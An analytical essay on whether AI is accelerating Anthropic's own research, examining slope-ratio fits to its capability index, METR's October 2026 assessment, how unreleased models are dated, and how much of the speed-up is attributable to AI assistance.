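Anthropic fits two straight lines to its record-setting models and divides one slope by the other:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

Anthropic repeated the fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and obtained slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Epoch searched thousands of dates for the best breakpoint, but Anthropic has too few data points for such a search to be informative.

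A short calculation shows why the ratio varies so widely. Suppose the old trend rises by *b* points a year and the newest model comes out *d* years after the breakpoint, *e* points above the old trend. The old trend would have gained *bd* points by then, and the new model gained *bd* + *e*. If the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model, then

slope ratio = (bd + e)/(bd) = 1 + e/(bd)

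Anthropic later published values for *b* and *e* in its discussion of Claude Opus 4.7. The trend through Claude Opus 4.6, fitted to eight models, rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The next table uses these values and also shows the ratio if Mythos Preview had scored two points lower:

| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Ratio at 5.8 points above trend (arithmetic) | Ratio at 3.8 points above trend (arithmetic) |
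|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The first three rows give a range similar to the published one, even though the model and its lead over the trend are the same in each. A later breakpoint spreads that lead over less time and makes the ratio more sensitive to error. One extra AECI point adds 0.15 to the ratio when the breakpoint is six months before the model's release, and 0.44 when it is two months before.

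Anthropic also checked whether new models tend to look like a break in the trend when they first appear, by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then. The check is useful because a new model may have been tested mostly on benchmarks where it does well, and later results could bring its score back to the trend.

### Releases that never enter the line

Anthropic leaves out any model that does not set a new company record. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the old trend, so it didn't affect the ratio. In a line fitted to Anthropic's Opus models alone, it would be the newest point. The ratio would then be about 1.4 with a breakpoint two months earlier and about 1.1 with one six months earlier, so there would be little sign of a speed-up.

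Most of the releases that followed were not part of the line either. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 in June. Between those two releases, on 9 June, Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Grouping by name would count that model as two entries, but only the higher-scoring one could be included in the line.

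Excluding these smaller releases makes sense for measuring how quickly Anthropic's best model improves. It also means that ordinary releases cannot weaken the evidence for a bend, even if they all lie on the old trend. Mythos Preview remains the record and keeps affecting the slope until a stronger model arrives.

### METR's assessment

METR examined the same trend using data that outsiders normally cannot see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff reviewed benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three recent unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or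 September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also had data for an unreleased model from 2022.

The published estimates now run from April to November:

| Source | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, October 2026 | 1.7 |
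| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model that Anthropic launched on 7 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. The 1.7 in its card is an estimate for Anthropic's models as a series.

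According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes its higher figure to the unreleased models, and thezvi likewise describes the estimate rising from 1.7 to 1.9 when the internal models are added. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's interval includes 1.7.

The newest models matter more for the shape of the trend. With only public models, as thezvi notes, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. If the old rate is still 13.6 points a year, models would stay about 5.8 points above the old trend after a single jump. With a slope ratio of 1.7 since October 2025, the gap would instead reach 9.5 points after one year, and with a ratio of 1.9 it would reach 12.2. If internal models have widened the gap that much, a single jump in April doesn't explain the data and the steeper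 line is the better description, though only a few models support it.

Epoch's public index allows a rough check on Anthropic's pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00 in June 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.42 in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June 2026. Scores rose 12.9 points a year between the first two models and 23.2 points a year between the last two, or 1.8 times as fast. The scores come from two separate fits of the index and only three models, so the close match with METR's figure is partly luck.

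The industry record rose at almost the same rate before and after GPT-5, so Anthropic's slope could double while the frontier as a whole advanced at a steady pace. Sonnet 4.5 was 3.6 points behind GPT-5 when it came out, and nine months later Anthropic held the record, so some of the company's faster progress was catching up. If Anthropic had been level with GPT-5 in September 2025, its slope would have been 15.7 points a year before that date and 18.0 after it, a speed-up of only about 1.15 times.

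METR acknowledges a similar problem with the baseline. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. That would raise the ratio even if the recent rate were ordinary. METR also notes that the AECI focuses on tasks with easily verified results, and that its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

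The concentration on verifiable tasks matters because benchmark trends may overstate what AI systems can do in real research, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In internal OpenAI data, the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predicted. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published comparable figures, so the argument does not contradict METR's slope. But it is a reason not to read a doubling on the AECI as a doubling in all kinds of research ability.

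Outsiders can't repeat METR's calculation because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, including the unwelcome finding, reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

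### Dating a model that has no release date

An unreleased model has no release date, so a trend estimate that includes it has to use another date, such as the day its training ended. Mixing that date with release dates can distort the slope. Using release dates throughout can also distort it if the delay between training and release changes.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months and each scores 6 points more than the last, a constant rate of 12 points a year. The table gives the month of release under three patterns of delay:

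| Model | Score | Training ends | Released after a constant 6 months | Released with a shrinking delay | Released with a growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 0 |
| B | 106 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 10 | Month 8 |
| C | 112 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 14 | Month 16 |
| D | 118 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Slope by release date | | | 12 points a year | 18 points a year | 9 points a year |

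With a constant delay, both kinds of date give the same slope. When the delay shrinks from six months to zero, the releases are four months apart instead of six, and progress looks 50% faster. When it grows from zero to six months, progress looks 25% slower. In general, if the delay changes by δ months for each month between the ends of training, then

slope by release date = slope by training date / (1 + δ)

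In the table, δ is −1/3 for the shrinking delay and +1/3 for the growing one. Competition could shorten delays, while safety testing or a decision to hold back a powerful model could lengthen them. A change in delay would not affect how quickly the developer's research is advancing.

A trend limited to released models is also out of date. With a constant six-month delay, model D already exists in month 18, but the best public model is C. If progress doubled in speed at month 12, the next model would finish training in month 18 with a score of 124 and reach the public in month 24, so the released models would show no change until a year after the speed-up began. Anthropic's staff would already have used the stronger model in their research by then, which makes the release date too late for studying how AI affects AI development.

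Including unreleased models removes this lag but can introduce an error at the end of the trend line. Suppose models are always released three months after training ends, and a researcher dates released models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training. Model C, with 112 points, is dated to month 15. Model D, still unreleased, is dated to month 18 and has 118 points. The line between them rises by 24 points a year, twice the true rate, because only C's date includes the three-month delay.

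The same mistake could matter for a ratio measured over one year. If the last model's date left out a two-month delay, 14 months of progress would appear to have taken 12, and a true ratio of 1.63 would look like 1.9. A mismatch of about six weeks would be enough to turn 1.7 into 1.9. These are rough upper estimates, since the errors would be this large only if the last model determined the whole later slope. It is unclear from the published accounts of METR's fit which date each model received, so the size of any such error is unknown.

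Anthropic doesn't fully state its dating rule either, but one of its checks refits the index at past release dates, which suggests that its series uses release dates. A consistent alternative would be to date every model, including old ones, by the end of training. This is difficult in practice because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run. As with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score should come from the version that existed on the chosen date.

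Internal models also add candidates for the frontier. If a data set includes every strong internal model from 2026 but mostly released models from 2024, the later period has more chances to set a record. METR's data includes an unreleased model from 2022, so its unreleased models are not all recent. A full list of unreleased models for both periods would make the comparison fairer.

### What caused the bend

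A steeper line could come from better algorithms, more computing power, a larger staff or help from AI. In April, Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but gave four reasons for not attributing a twofold acceleration to AI.

Most directly, the people behind the identifiable advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic shared more detail with external reviewers but not with the public. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than first reported. This checked for exaggerated successes, but Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims this way.

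Timing was another reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, and a sound one. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, which older models may have assisted. Its own effect would appear only in later models. Because of this delay, by the time an AI-driven acceleration appears in the ratio, the models that caused it have already been in use for some time.

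The remaining reason was that faster work by individuals does not speed up research by the same factor. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Researchers still need computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

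A simple version of this relation raises productivity to a fixed power:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

If doubling the rate of progress requires a 40-fold productivity gain, then the exponent ε is ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A 4-fold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. That gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast, which is still less than double. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain can't be taken as the company's.

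Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note on METR's site, estimates from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output. The estimate assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. Even if it is right, doubling output would speed up progress by only about 14% under the relation above.

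METR combined several kinds of evidence to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one obvious explanation. With great uncertainty, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

A separate measure fits that account. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Anthropic rates how much of its research and development AI performs. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. The share of work it led rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI-led work was therefore too rare to explain a speed-up that began in October 2025. It may have contributed later, and AI assistance with work that people led could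 have contributed throughout.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. This is in tension with the company's reasoning in April, when it expected a dramatic acceleration to require AI that could replace many senior researchers or that had extreme abilities in a few key areas. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

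Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how AI's share is counted. If the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to 1.72 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). For AI to double the pace at that share, the total speed-up would have to be 2.25, which is inside METR's interval. The result also depends on the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already used some AI. If AI made them 10% faster during that period, a pace 1.72 times the baseline is about 1.9 times the pace without AI.

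Cotra, quoted by thezvi, took METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the same statement, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands under the policy.
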